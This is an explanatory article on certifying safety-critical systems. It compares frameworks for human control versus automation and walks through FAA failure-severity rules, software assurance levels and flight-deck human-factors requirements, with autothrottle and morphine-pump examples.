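# Testing human control and machine automation separately in safety-critical certification

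## Why human control and automation are treated as two properties

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated requirements. An airliner needs certification before it carries passengers. Medical devices and cars go through comparable procedures under other names. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration grants many devices *clearance*, a finding that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In Europe and many other places, an authority grants *type approval* to a model of car, and the maker may then build copies without getting each one approved. The legal effects differ, but "certification" can refer to all three procedures because each involves comparing evidence with written requirements.

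A requirement is a condition the product must meet, and a means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that it does. For example, a hospital pump might deliver a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. One requirement might be that the pump never delivers a second dose within eight minutes of the first. A technician could show this with a bench test, pressing the button repeatedly while an instrument records the flow. Another requirement might be that nurses can set the eight-minute interval correctly. A bench test can't show this, so someone has to watch nurses set the pump.

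The assessor of such a product therefore tends to have two files. The file on the machine contains failure analyses and the results of hardware and software tests, which show how the machine behaves in the conditions its engineers thought to list and how rarely it should fail. The file on the operator contains records of pilots, nurses, patients or drivers doing set tasks, which show whether they could read the displays and do the tasks in the situations tested. The assessor may find both files in good order and still not know whether a person could take charge when the machine goes wrong.

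Automation is the use of a machine to sense, analyse, decide or act where a person otherwise could. Human control is a person's power to determine what a system does. The two are assessed separately because how much a machine does is not a reliable measure of how much a person controls. For decades engineers commonly described them as opposite ends of one scale, which would make a separate assessment of human control almost redundant.

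### One line, then four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. They listed ten levels of automation, which later writers applied in other fields. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and the person takes every decision and action. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward the computer acts on its own. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

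Sheridan recalled in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the list was a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. He and Verplank never intended it as design guidance. It has obvious gaps as a measure. Levels 5 and 6 differ in how much authority the person has, while levels 7 to 9 differ mostly in what the person is told. Level 6 also doesn't specify how long the person has to veto an action, so two seconds and two minutes count the same, though most people could do very little in two seconds.

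A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bedside monitor may collect and interpret a heart rhythm without human help but leave a doctor to choose and give the treatment, so its automation is high in the first two stages and low in the last two. The model was meant to help people decide which functions to automate and how far, mainly by considering the effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

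### Shneiderman's two axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought the stages had not gone far enough. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he complained that they refined the old scale but kept full automation as the implied goal. This is slightly unfair to the model, whose creators put the operator's performance first. But he was right on his main point, that within each stage a higher level still meant the machine did more and the person less. He proposed a chart with separate axes, with automation running from low to high along the bottom and human control from low to high up the side.

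High automation with low human control suits actions that leave no time for a person to act, and Shneiderman's examples include airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. High human control with low automation suits activities where the goal is mastery, such as riding a bicycle or playing the piano. He classes clocks, mousetraps and land mines as low in both. His goal for complex, poorly understood tasks that people carry out in varying conditions is a high level of both. In a phone camera, for example, the software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer frames the picture, picks the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus.

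Nobody can control an airbag during a crash, so certification has to rest almost entirely on evidence that the machine itself works safely. Shneiderman therefore asks for extremely careful design of such systems, extensive testing, and monitoring of their use at scale.

He also marked two danger zones at the edges of the chart. Excessive automation is at the far right, and his example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual omitted an automatic system that pilots might need to override. Excessive human control is along the top, where people can make a deadly mistake that a simple guard would have prevented. Aviation has many such guards. For instance, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

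A recent overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), restates the two dangers more loosely, as high automation with low human control and high human control with low automation. Taken literally, that wording would count airbags and bicycles as dangerous. The 2020 version is more useful to an assessor because it allows for products in which low human control is the right choice.

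### Four ways to deliver morphine

Shneiderman's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients recovering from surgery, with severe cancer, or in hospice care regulate their own pain relief. He sketches four designs, one for each corner of the chart.

The simplest example is a morphine drip bag. It delivers a fixed amount regularly, regardless of what the patient feels or a sensor might detect, so both automation and human control are low.

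If a designer adds only automation, the result is what Shneiderman (2021) called an automatic dispenser on the slides of a later talk. The machine varies doses according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. Those sensors do not assess the perceived pain being treated, and the patient has little means of correcting the machine.

Adding human control alone produces a patient-guided dispenser. The patient squeezes a trigger to control the dose, its frequency and the total. Because a patient could overdose, this design needs an interlock, typically a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours. The lockout alone would allow a maximum of 6 to 10 doses an hour, depending on its length, or 24 to 40 over four hours. Only the limit on the total restrains a patient who squeezes at every opportunity.

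The fourth design keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning, which set a suitable dose using data about the patient and disease and prevent an overdose. Patients can ask how the device works and why it limits their medication. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the records.

The comparison does show that human control can vary independently of automation, since the drip bag and the patient-guided dispenser both have little automation but differ greatly in what the patient can decide. It also shows that placing designs on the chart takes a lot of judgement. A lockout is a form of automation, a timer that overrides the patient, but the design that depends on it is in the low-automation half. In the fourth design, staff in another room have some of the extra human control, and the patient may have less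 say than before because an algorithm now chooses the dose. The chart's single axis for human control does not record who has that control.

### No unit on either axis

Shneiderman gives no unit for either axis and no procedure for placing a product on the chart, so readers who disagree about a placement have no way to settle it. For example, he cites spell checking as automation that designers have carefully arranged to keep the user in control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, puts a word processor with a spell checker in the corner where both automation and control are low.

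Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to diverse tasks, among the directions for research. The tie to tasks matters because a pump can give a nurse full control over stopping a dose but very poor control over working out why an alarm has sounded, so an average of the two would mislead anyone who relied on it. A design team that wants a reminder to think about both axes doesn't need units, but an authority does. If it wrote "high human control" into a regulation without them, makers wouldn't know what to demonstrate and assessors would have no grounds for a refusal.

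### Whether the axes are independent

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes human control and automation as independent axes. This could mean only that they are distinct properties, each needing its own measurement, even if one affects the other, as a car's speed affects its stopping distance. It could also mean, more strongly, that changing the automation does not change the person's control. The weaker claim is enough to justify two files, but an assessor could judge each file without looking at the other only if the stronger claim were true.

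*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case against that stronger claim nearly forty years before the chart. It was mainly about process plants, where automatic equipment ran normal operation and a human operator was to step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge begins with the point that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may therefore have become a novice, and will have to take over just when the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual.

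Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

An operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. An operator who has to take over at once must act on minimal information. Constant watching would help, but Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone must then notice when an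 alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Finally, she argues that a computer following fully specified rules can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how useful that check is. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

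A product that moves right on Shneiderman's chart, toward more automation, will therefore also tend to move down, toward less human control, unless someone works to maintain that control. Better automation can weaken human control further, because rarer failures give the operator less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

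Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and observation of industry, with no new experiment. It gives no rate at which skill fades. The half-hour figure comes from vigilance research published in 1950, and nobody should apply it unaltered to a pilot or driver who has other things to do. She establishes the likely direction of the effect and gives a convincing mechanism for it, but an assessor needs other evidence to estimate its size for a given product.

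Shneiderman cited Bainbridge in 2020 and conceded that de-skilling, and the difficulty of staying vigilant with less to do, remained unsolved. He came closest to a reply in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), where he suggested that designers consider the degree of control task by task, which features the person controls and which the computer controls, over what time frame each is in charge, and how the division changes as a technology matures. In aviation, for example, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond and pilots fly the aircraft minute by minute. Ground controllers and airline managers alter flight plans over hours, and managers decide on maintenance from week to week.

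Time frames resolve part of the objection. A person who will never have to do the fast task does not need to keep the skill for it, just as few householders practise switching their heating on and off by hand. But Bainbridge was writing about people who must take over the fast task when the machine fails. For these operators, Shneiderman proposed AI that engages and alerts them and gives them immediate feedback on their performance. He said that this can increase vigilance, but he offered no data, and somebody would also have to monitor this additional automatic system.

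Bainbridge's own remedies were more demanding. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or practise on simulators. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. So a system may well achieve both high human control and high automation, but keeping both high depends partly on the airline, hospital or plant that runs it. This is a problem for certification, which examines a product at one date. Operators fresh from training may pass a test that they would fail after two years of watching the automation work.

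### The parts of human control

Before anyone can test human control they have to divide it, since a person can hold one part of it and lack the rest.

*Authority* is the right to determine what the system does and the means to intervene, such as a switch, a pedal or a veto that the machine obeys. *Awareness* is knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing and what the system is likely to do next. The person also needs *time and skill* to turn authority and awareness into useful action. A nurse who may stop a pump but does not know that it is over-delivering has authority without awareness. A driver who notices only half a second before impact that the car is leaving its lane has awareness and a steering wheel but no time to act.

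Authority, awareness, skill and time require different kinds of evidence. Engineers can establish much of authority by reviewing the design and running bench tests, such as pressing stop to check that the pump stops. Tests of awareness and skill need human participants. Time requires evidence from both engineers, who know how quickly a failure becomes dangerous, and human-factors specialists, who know how long people take to respond. Someone then has to compare the two figures.

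Tsamados et al. (2024) define operational human control as the decision-making and actions by which human operators ensure that deployed AI systems are effective, meaning performant, safe, ethical and legally compliant. This is a sensible statement of what control is for, but it is less useful for testing control and automation separately because it includes the quality of the result. A very reliable machine with an inattentive operator would produce good results for a long time, and an assessor who looked only at results could mistake the machine's reliability for the operator's control.

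### Two older traditions

Existing standards for aircraft, medical devices and cars grew from separate traditions in engineering and human factors, not from Shneiderman's framework, which is much newer. Safety engineers developed methods for finding out how equipment fails and how often. Human-factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment, and much of their early work on automation came out of aviation psychology.

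The human-factors field had published guidance on automation long before 2020. *Human Factors Design Guide Update* (Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt, 2001), from the Federal Aviation Administration's technical centre, revised a chapter of automation guidelines in an existing design guide. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (HFES, 2022) of Shneiderman's later book, the reviewer welcomed him as a kindred spirit from computer science. The reviewer also remarked that many of his points echoed those the human-factors community had been making for 40 years, and wished he had cited more of its recent research.

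The match between the two axes and the assessor's two files is convenient for the reader, but the files would exist without it. The framework provides terms for asking what each file leaves out, but it is not a means of compliance, so citing it demonstrates nothing to an authority. The two professions also brought their own measures, with safety engineers working largely in failure rates and human-factors specialists recording errors, response times and workload ratings.

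## Testing the automation and recording what it assumes about the operator

To assess an airliner's automation, safety engineers first list what each system does, then identify how it could fail, rate how severe each failure would be and set a limit on how often it may happen. They then gather evidence that the design stays within those limits. Assumptions about the pilots affect the severity rating, and therefore how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce about the machine.

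An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed. In a hypothetical fault, a faulty speed signal makes it reduce thrust to idle during the final approach and keep it there, so the aircraft slows down. Unless a pilot notices in time and pushes the thrust levers forward, the aircraft stalls too close to the ground to recover.

The US requirement for such systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), which covers most equipment on large airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching requirement, CS 25.1309. The main guide to the US requirement is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It describes one accepted way to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another.

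### Listing functions and failures

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. Before the design is complete, they examine what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do and how each function could fail. The autothrottle, for example, is supposed to hold speed. It could stop doing so, or it could command too much or too little thrust, with or without a warning to the crew. The list of failures can be short even when the software is complex. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

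Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, set out the work in detail. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including how to decide the rigour each part needs. ARP4761A covers the safety analyses. One of these, failure modes and effects analysis, starts from a part and traces what happens if it fails. Another, fault tree analysis, starts from an outcome such as "thrust stays at idle" and works back to the combinations of faults that could produce it.

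### Severity and the one-in-a-billion limit

The table below gives the five severity classes in the FAA's circular and the limit for each. The last two columns refer to DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software.

| Class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on crew | Limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None | E | 0 |
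| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | Too much work or distress to rely on them | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

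The limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion flight hours, dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts it, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That suggested a limit of one per ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up the rates of all such failures proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share of that limit.

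The figure of 100 was chosen for convenience. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach five times the original total. The FAA defends the values on the grounds that aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have had acceptable safety in service. It also says that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them does not prove compliance if experience shows that the failure can occur.

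Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure, however low its probability. A designer therefore can't rely on a single part just because it is extremely reliable.

### How engineers calculate such a small number

Engineers calculate failure rates as low as one per billion hours from the failure rates of parts, because nobody can demonstrate such low rates by flying. To be 95% confident of that rate, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours.

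A part with a constant failure rate λ has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of failing during time t, which is almost exactly λt when λt is small. Suppose the autothrottle's speed sensor gives a dangerously wrong signal four times per million hours, and a typical flight lasts two hours. The probability of a wrong signal on one flight is 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the design has two independent sensors, both known to be working at the start, and thrust drops only if both fail, the probability is (8 × 10⁻⁶)², or 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight. Dividing by two hours gives 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, which is well within the limit.

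Most of that improvement depends on the failures being independent. Two sensors can share a power supply or be affected by the same maintenance mistake, so that one event disables both. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so engineers also look for shared causes, such as leaking fluid, fire or a common design error. The resulting estimate depends on how well they do this search. Component data are also imprecise, so the FAA allows a calculated figure to exceed the limit for catastrophic failures by a factor of up to three.

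The calculation also changes if a sensor can fail without anyone knowing, because such a fault, called a latent failure, may already be present when the flight begins. If the second sensor fails this way four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 250 hours, the probability that it is already broken rises to one in a thousand just before each check.

### What the 2024 rule changed

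Latent failures were a main reason for the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect that September. Earlier US regulations did not prevent an aircraft from being certified when a hidden fault and just one more failure could cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and minimise how long any others can stay hidden. This requirement does not apply if the design meets its main limits even when the analysis assumes that the hidden failure has already happened.

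Stricter limits apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is present must then be no more than one in a thousand, and the remaining failures must occur no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. The one-in-a-billion limit also applies and may be the strictest. With the sensor rates above, the one-in-a-thousand limit would allow 250 hours between checks, but the one-in-a-billion limit would allow only about 62.

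The rule also added definitions of the main severity and probability terms to the regulation, introduced the "hazardous" class to the US scheme, and required manufacturers to list necessary maintenance checks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. It brought engine installations under the same general criteria as other systems. It still differs slightly from the European text, for example in how far each authority exempts jammed flight controls from the probability requirements.

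The draft rule said that the applicant must provide information about unsafe conditions to the crew. During the rulemaking, Transport Canada pointed out that a manufacturer could take this to mean documents or training, when the rule was meant to require alerts in the cockpit. The FAA changed the wording to require the aircraft and its systems to provide the information, and added that the crew must be able to act on it "in a timely manner".

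Transport Canada also wanted the definitions of major and hazardous failures to mention how hard a pilot must work to keep control, which test pilots already consider when they judge an aircraft's handling. The FAA refused because the definitions already covered workload and the change would have made them differ from Europe's. The Canadian wording would have given assessors something more specific to test, although matching definitions save manufacturers from doing the same analysis twice.

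The new rule applies to new designs and to significant changes to old ones, so an assessor needs to check which version of the rule applies to a given aircraft.

### Levels for software

Engineers can estimate how often sensors will wear out or break, but software does not wear out. *Aviation Software*, a chapter of design requirements from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), explains that software needs different treatment because faulty software will fail every time it is given the same inputs under the same conditions. Engineers can identify the consequences of such a failure but cannot assign it a meaningful likelihood.

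Testing every possible state of a complex system is also impossible or impractical. Authorities therefore ask for development assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The development assurance level depends on the worst credible consequence of an error, and ranges from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic). ARP4754B describes how to assign levels to functions and then to hardware and software. It allows somewhat lower levels where that consequence would require errors in two independently developed parts. DASA still refers to the previous edition, ARP4754A.

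For software, DO-178C sets a list of objectives for each level, covering planning, requirements, code, testing and change control. The table above gives the usual counts, but supplements for particular techniques can add to them, and an applicant should agree the exact list with the authority. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires someone other than the developer to do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with five at level C.

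The required test coverage also increases. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the program. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires tests that make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests that show each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose that a low-speed alert should sound if the aircraft is airborne and either its speed is below a threshold or its speed is falling fast. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

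| Test | Airborne | Speed below threshold | Speed falling fast | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is airborne, and the alert changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the speed threshold in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the falling speed. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2. If the programmer had forgotten about falling speed altogether, both would still give the right answer, and only test 4 would reveal the mistake. The saving grows with the number of conditions, because ten conditions have 1,024 combinations but can need as few as 11 tests. (Models that learn from data contain few written decisions of this kind, so MC/DC says little about them.)

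MC/DC is strong evidence that the tests have exercised the logic thoroughly, but it provides no evidence that the threshold is set at the right speed or that a pilot who hears the alert will know what to do.

### How the crew enters the rating

When engineers rate a failure, they consider what would make it better or worse, including whether the crew can recognise it and act. *Operator credit* is the reduction in a failure's rated severity or risk that comes from assuming a person will notice and correct it. A failure rated major needs much less evidence than one rated catastrophic. For a major failure, a design review and a good service record are usually enough if the equipment resembles something already in service. A catastrophic failure normally needs a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities.

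The FAA allows this credit only if the manufacturer verifies that the system gives the expected indications, and that the crew will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary actions in time. The crew's response must not need exceptional skill or strength or jeopardise other safety tasks, and it cannot replace proper design. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review the assumptions together, and complex cases may need a simulator or flight test. The flight manual must describe the actions that the rating relies on.

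Once the reviewers are satisfied, the analysis can treat the crew's action as accomplished, which in effect assumes that the crew never fails to take it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. Its circular gives accepted probabilities for a lavatory fire, a strong crosswind and an abandoned landing, but none for a pilot missing an alert.

A reasonable argument for leaving out the number is that human error depends on context. A misleading display might cause nearly every crew that uses it to make a mistake, and a general error rate taken from other tasks would hide this. *Three laws good*, a 2018 conference paper by Cook, Simpson and colleagues, engineers at BAE Systems, cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's complaint that engineers either ignore people in hazard analysis or treat them as if they fail randomly, like hardware. But a simple yes or no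 doesn't show how reliable the crew would have to be for the rating to make sense.

The FAA asks manufacturers to examine what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. A severe result can trigger further requirements for alerts and for evaluating the crew's response, but it does not automatically cancel the credit. In the 2024 circular, the FAA also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law. Congress passed that law after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The hazard rating of the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software had depended partly on assumed pilot responses.

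### Where the assumed seconds come from

Assumed response times come largely from guidance on flight testing and on autopilots, including the FAA's circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems*. The guidance divides the response into *recognition* and *reaction*. Recognition ends when a pilot in ordinary service could be expected to realise that something needs correcting, because of an alert, an unusual movement of the aircraft or a change in the controls. Reaction is the delay between that point and the start of the pilot's recovery. The figures long used for reaction are three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, when a pilot may have both hands off the controls, and one second during manoeuvres and approach, when the pilot should be paying closer attention.

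In a typical test, engineers introduce a fault into the autopilot. The test pilot waits for the recognition point, counts off the set delay and then recovers, while instruments record the loss of height, the bank angle and the loads on the aircraft. The result is good evidence that the aircraft can stay within the limits if the pilot starts to recover at the set time.

The test does not measure whether pilots respond in that time, because the procedure sets the delay and the test pilot knows that a fault is coming. The total response time also depends on where the engineers place the recognition point. If a pilot is confused for ten seconds before recognizing the fault and then takes one second to react, the Response takes eleven seconds. An assessor should therefore ask for the whole interval from the start of the failure and the reason for each part.

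### One failure rated twice

The autothrottle fault shows how much can depend on this judgement. Suppose the alert sounds at 125 knots, the aircraft loses one knot each second, and it stalls at 108 knots. The crew then have 17 seconds. The engines take eight seconds to recover from idle, so a pilot must push the levers forward within nine seconds of the alert.

A manufacturer might assume that pilots recognise the problem two seconds after the alert and react one second later, which leaves six seconds to spare. If the reviewers accept its claim of credit for the pilots' response, the failure is classified as major. But the reviewers might doubt that a busy crew, expecting the autothrottle to manage the speed, would work out what was happening within nine seconds. They would then refuse the credit, and the failure would be classified as catastrophic.

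| | Credit accepted | Credit refused |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Limit per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| One sensor, failing at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | Acceptable | 4,000 times too frequent, and forbidden as a single failure |
| Autothrottle software | Level C, 62 objectives | Level A, 71 objectives |
| Test coverage | Every statement | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |

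If the reviewers refused credit, the manufacturer would have to add an independent sensor or change the design, perhaps by preventing the autothrottle from holding idle thrust near the ground. The sensor and software are the same in both columns, which differ only in what the reviewers expect a pilot to do in nine seconds.

Accepting credit also means that the alert must be reliable. If the autothrottle failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a missing alert to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Since the sensor fails four times per million hours, the alert may be unavailable in no more than about one in 4,000 of those failures. The FAA does not require the same calculation for the pilot, but a crew that missed the alert more than once in 4,000 times would also push the crash rate above one in a billion hours.

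To show that directly, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 12,000 simulator trials without a single miss. The calculation is crude because it treats each miss as a random event. Even so, a study in which 20 crews all respond correctly would leave much of the claim to judgement, because that result is compatible with a true miss rate of about one in seven.

### Medical devices and industrial systems

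Other industries use different scales, but assumptions about people can reduce the required rigour there too. IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. Manufacturers use it alongside ISO 14971, which covers risk management for the whole device. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in industry. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the car standard ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508.

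| Standard | Scale | What determines the result | Numerical target | Where the person enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Software classes A to C, with C the strictest | The worst harm the software could contribute to, after allowing for controls outside it | None | Clinical procedures can count as outside controls and lower the class |
| ISO 14971 | No fixed scale | The probability and severity of harm | The manufacturer sets its own criteria | A user's chance to notice a problem can lower the estimated probability of harm |
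| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest | How much a safety function must reduce the risk | In continuous use, from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at level 4 | The possibility that people can avoid the danger can lower the level |

The letter grades for medical and aircraft software run in opposite directions, so class A medical software needs the least evidence and level A aircraft software needs the most. The numerical targets are not directly comparable either, because those in IEC 61508 apply to a safety function and those in the aircraft rules apply to a failure condition.

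Software that controls the morphine pump from the previous section could kill a patient by delivering too much, so it would normally be in class C. A manufacturer could justify a lower class by adding a separate mechanical limit on the flow. It would have a much weaker case if it relied on nurses checking the pump often enough to catch an overdose, because ISO 14971 ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last.

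Cost gives designers a reason to prefer the weaker argument. Cook and colleagues use the term residualisation for what happens when a project leaves out difficult conditions because verifying software for them would be too expensive, and the operator inherits them. A vessel's steering software may cope with all control surfaces working, or with one broken. Every further combination of faults adds to the cost of testing, so the cheapest solution is to hand control to a person. The paper relies on selected cases and has no data on how often this happens. The incentive is real, though, and an assessor can look for it by asking which failures the software does not handle and who is supposed to handle them.

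### Correct software and a wrong requirement

Cook and colleagues quote Leveson's judgement that most software-related safety problems come from requirements rather than coding errors. One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused software that worked as intended on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's greater horizontal motion produced a number too large for the program to convert.

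A requirement can be wrong about a person in the same way. Suppose that the low-speed alert must sound at 125 knots, and that its software has met every objective for level A and sounds the alert at that speed every time. If pilots need 12 seconds to understand what the autothrottle has done, the alert still comes three seconds too late, and more software testing will not reveal this. Bainbridge's argument implies that years of reliable autothrottle service make pilots more likely to take that long.

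The aviation process does require manufacturers to validate requirements by checking that they are complete and correct, in addition to checking that the software meets them. Validating a requirement that depends on human behaviour takes evidence from people. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. An authority can find that a manufacturer has followed an accepted method even though no one has experimentally tested a nine-second assumption in that method.

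It therefore helps to record each assumption in a form that someone outside the software team can test. For every failure with operator credit, the record should give the cue the person will receive, the action they must take, the time they are assumed to need, the time available and what happens if they do nothing. It should also state whether the assumed time comes from trials with representative users, service experience or a convention. In the autothrottle example, an assessor reading the record would find the three-second response that both the single sensor and the level C software depend on.

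## Testing pilots' control of flight-deck systems

The safety assessment of the autothrottle relied on a pilot to push the thrust levers forward within nine seconds of an alert. Evidence on whether pilots would do so belongs in the assessor's file on the operator. For a large airliner, the main requirement behind that file is 14 CFR 25.1302, and its European counterpart is CS 25.1302. Both cover the equipment that pilots use from their seats to fly the aircraft.

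The main US guide to the rule is the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The FAA wants applicants to study crew errors with methods "separate and distinct from" the system safety assessment.

The rule grew out of accidents in the 1990s in which crews misunderstood automation or worked against it. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the same knob set both. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. The FAA set up a team to study the problem, and its 1996 report, *The Interfaces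 Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, found weaknesses in how crews of several makes of aircraft managed automation and kept track of what it was doing. A working group of US and European specialists then drafted the rule, which EASA adopted in 2007 and the FAA in 2013.

### What 25.1302 requires

*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its current federal regulations, requires the applicant (the company seeking approval) to show that trained and qualified pilots can safely perform all the tasks that go with the equipment's intended functions. The applicant must show this for each item alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. A traffic display that works on a bench can still fail this requirement if the thrust levers, in their normal position, block the pilots' view of it.

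Paragraph (a) requires the flight deck to have the controls and information pilots need for their tasks. For an autothrottle, pilots need a way to set the target speed, a way to disconnect the system, and a display of the target and actual speeds. The applicant lists the tasks and shows that the controls and information are sufficient for each one.

Paragraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear and suitably precise. Extra digits can count against a display if they make it harder to read. Pilots must be able to reach and use the controls and information in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of the task, so a menu may hold a setting that crews rarely change but not an emergency control. Pilots must also be able to see the effects of their actions whenever safe operation depends on knowing them.

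Paragraph (c) requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous". The FAA interprets this to mean that a qualified crew can know what the system is doing and why, without needing to know its code. For example, an autopilot may respond differently to the same button in different modes, and the pilot must be able to tell which response to expect. The circular therefore recommends displays that let the crew answer "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?"

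The same paragraph requires a design that lets the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. They must be able to recognise when they need to act, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked. This requires awareness and enough time, as well as the authority that a disconnect button would give them.

The FAA does not apply paragraph (c) to systems that pilots merely switch on or off, or that run by themselves. Its examples are digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swinging. This exemption is reasonable if the crew never has to deal with the system's behaviour. An assessor should check that the safety assessment does not rely on a pilot to notice and correct a failure of such a system.

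Paragraph (d) accepts that good crews using good equipment will still make mistakes. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors that the applicant can reasonably expect in service. It can do this in several ways:

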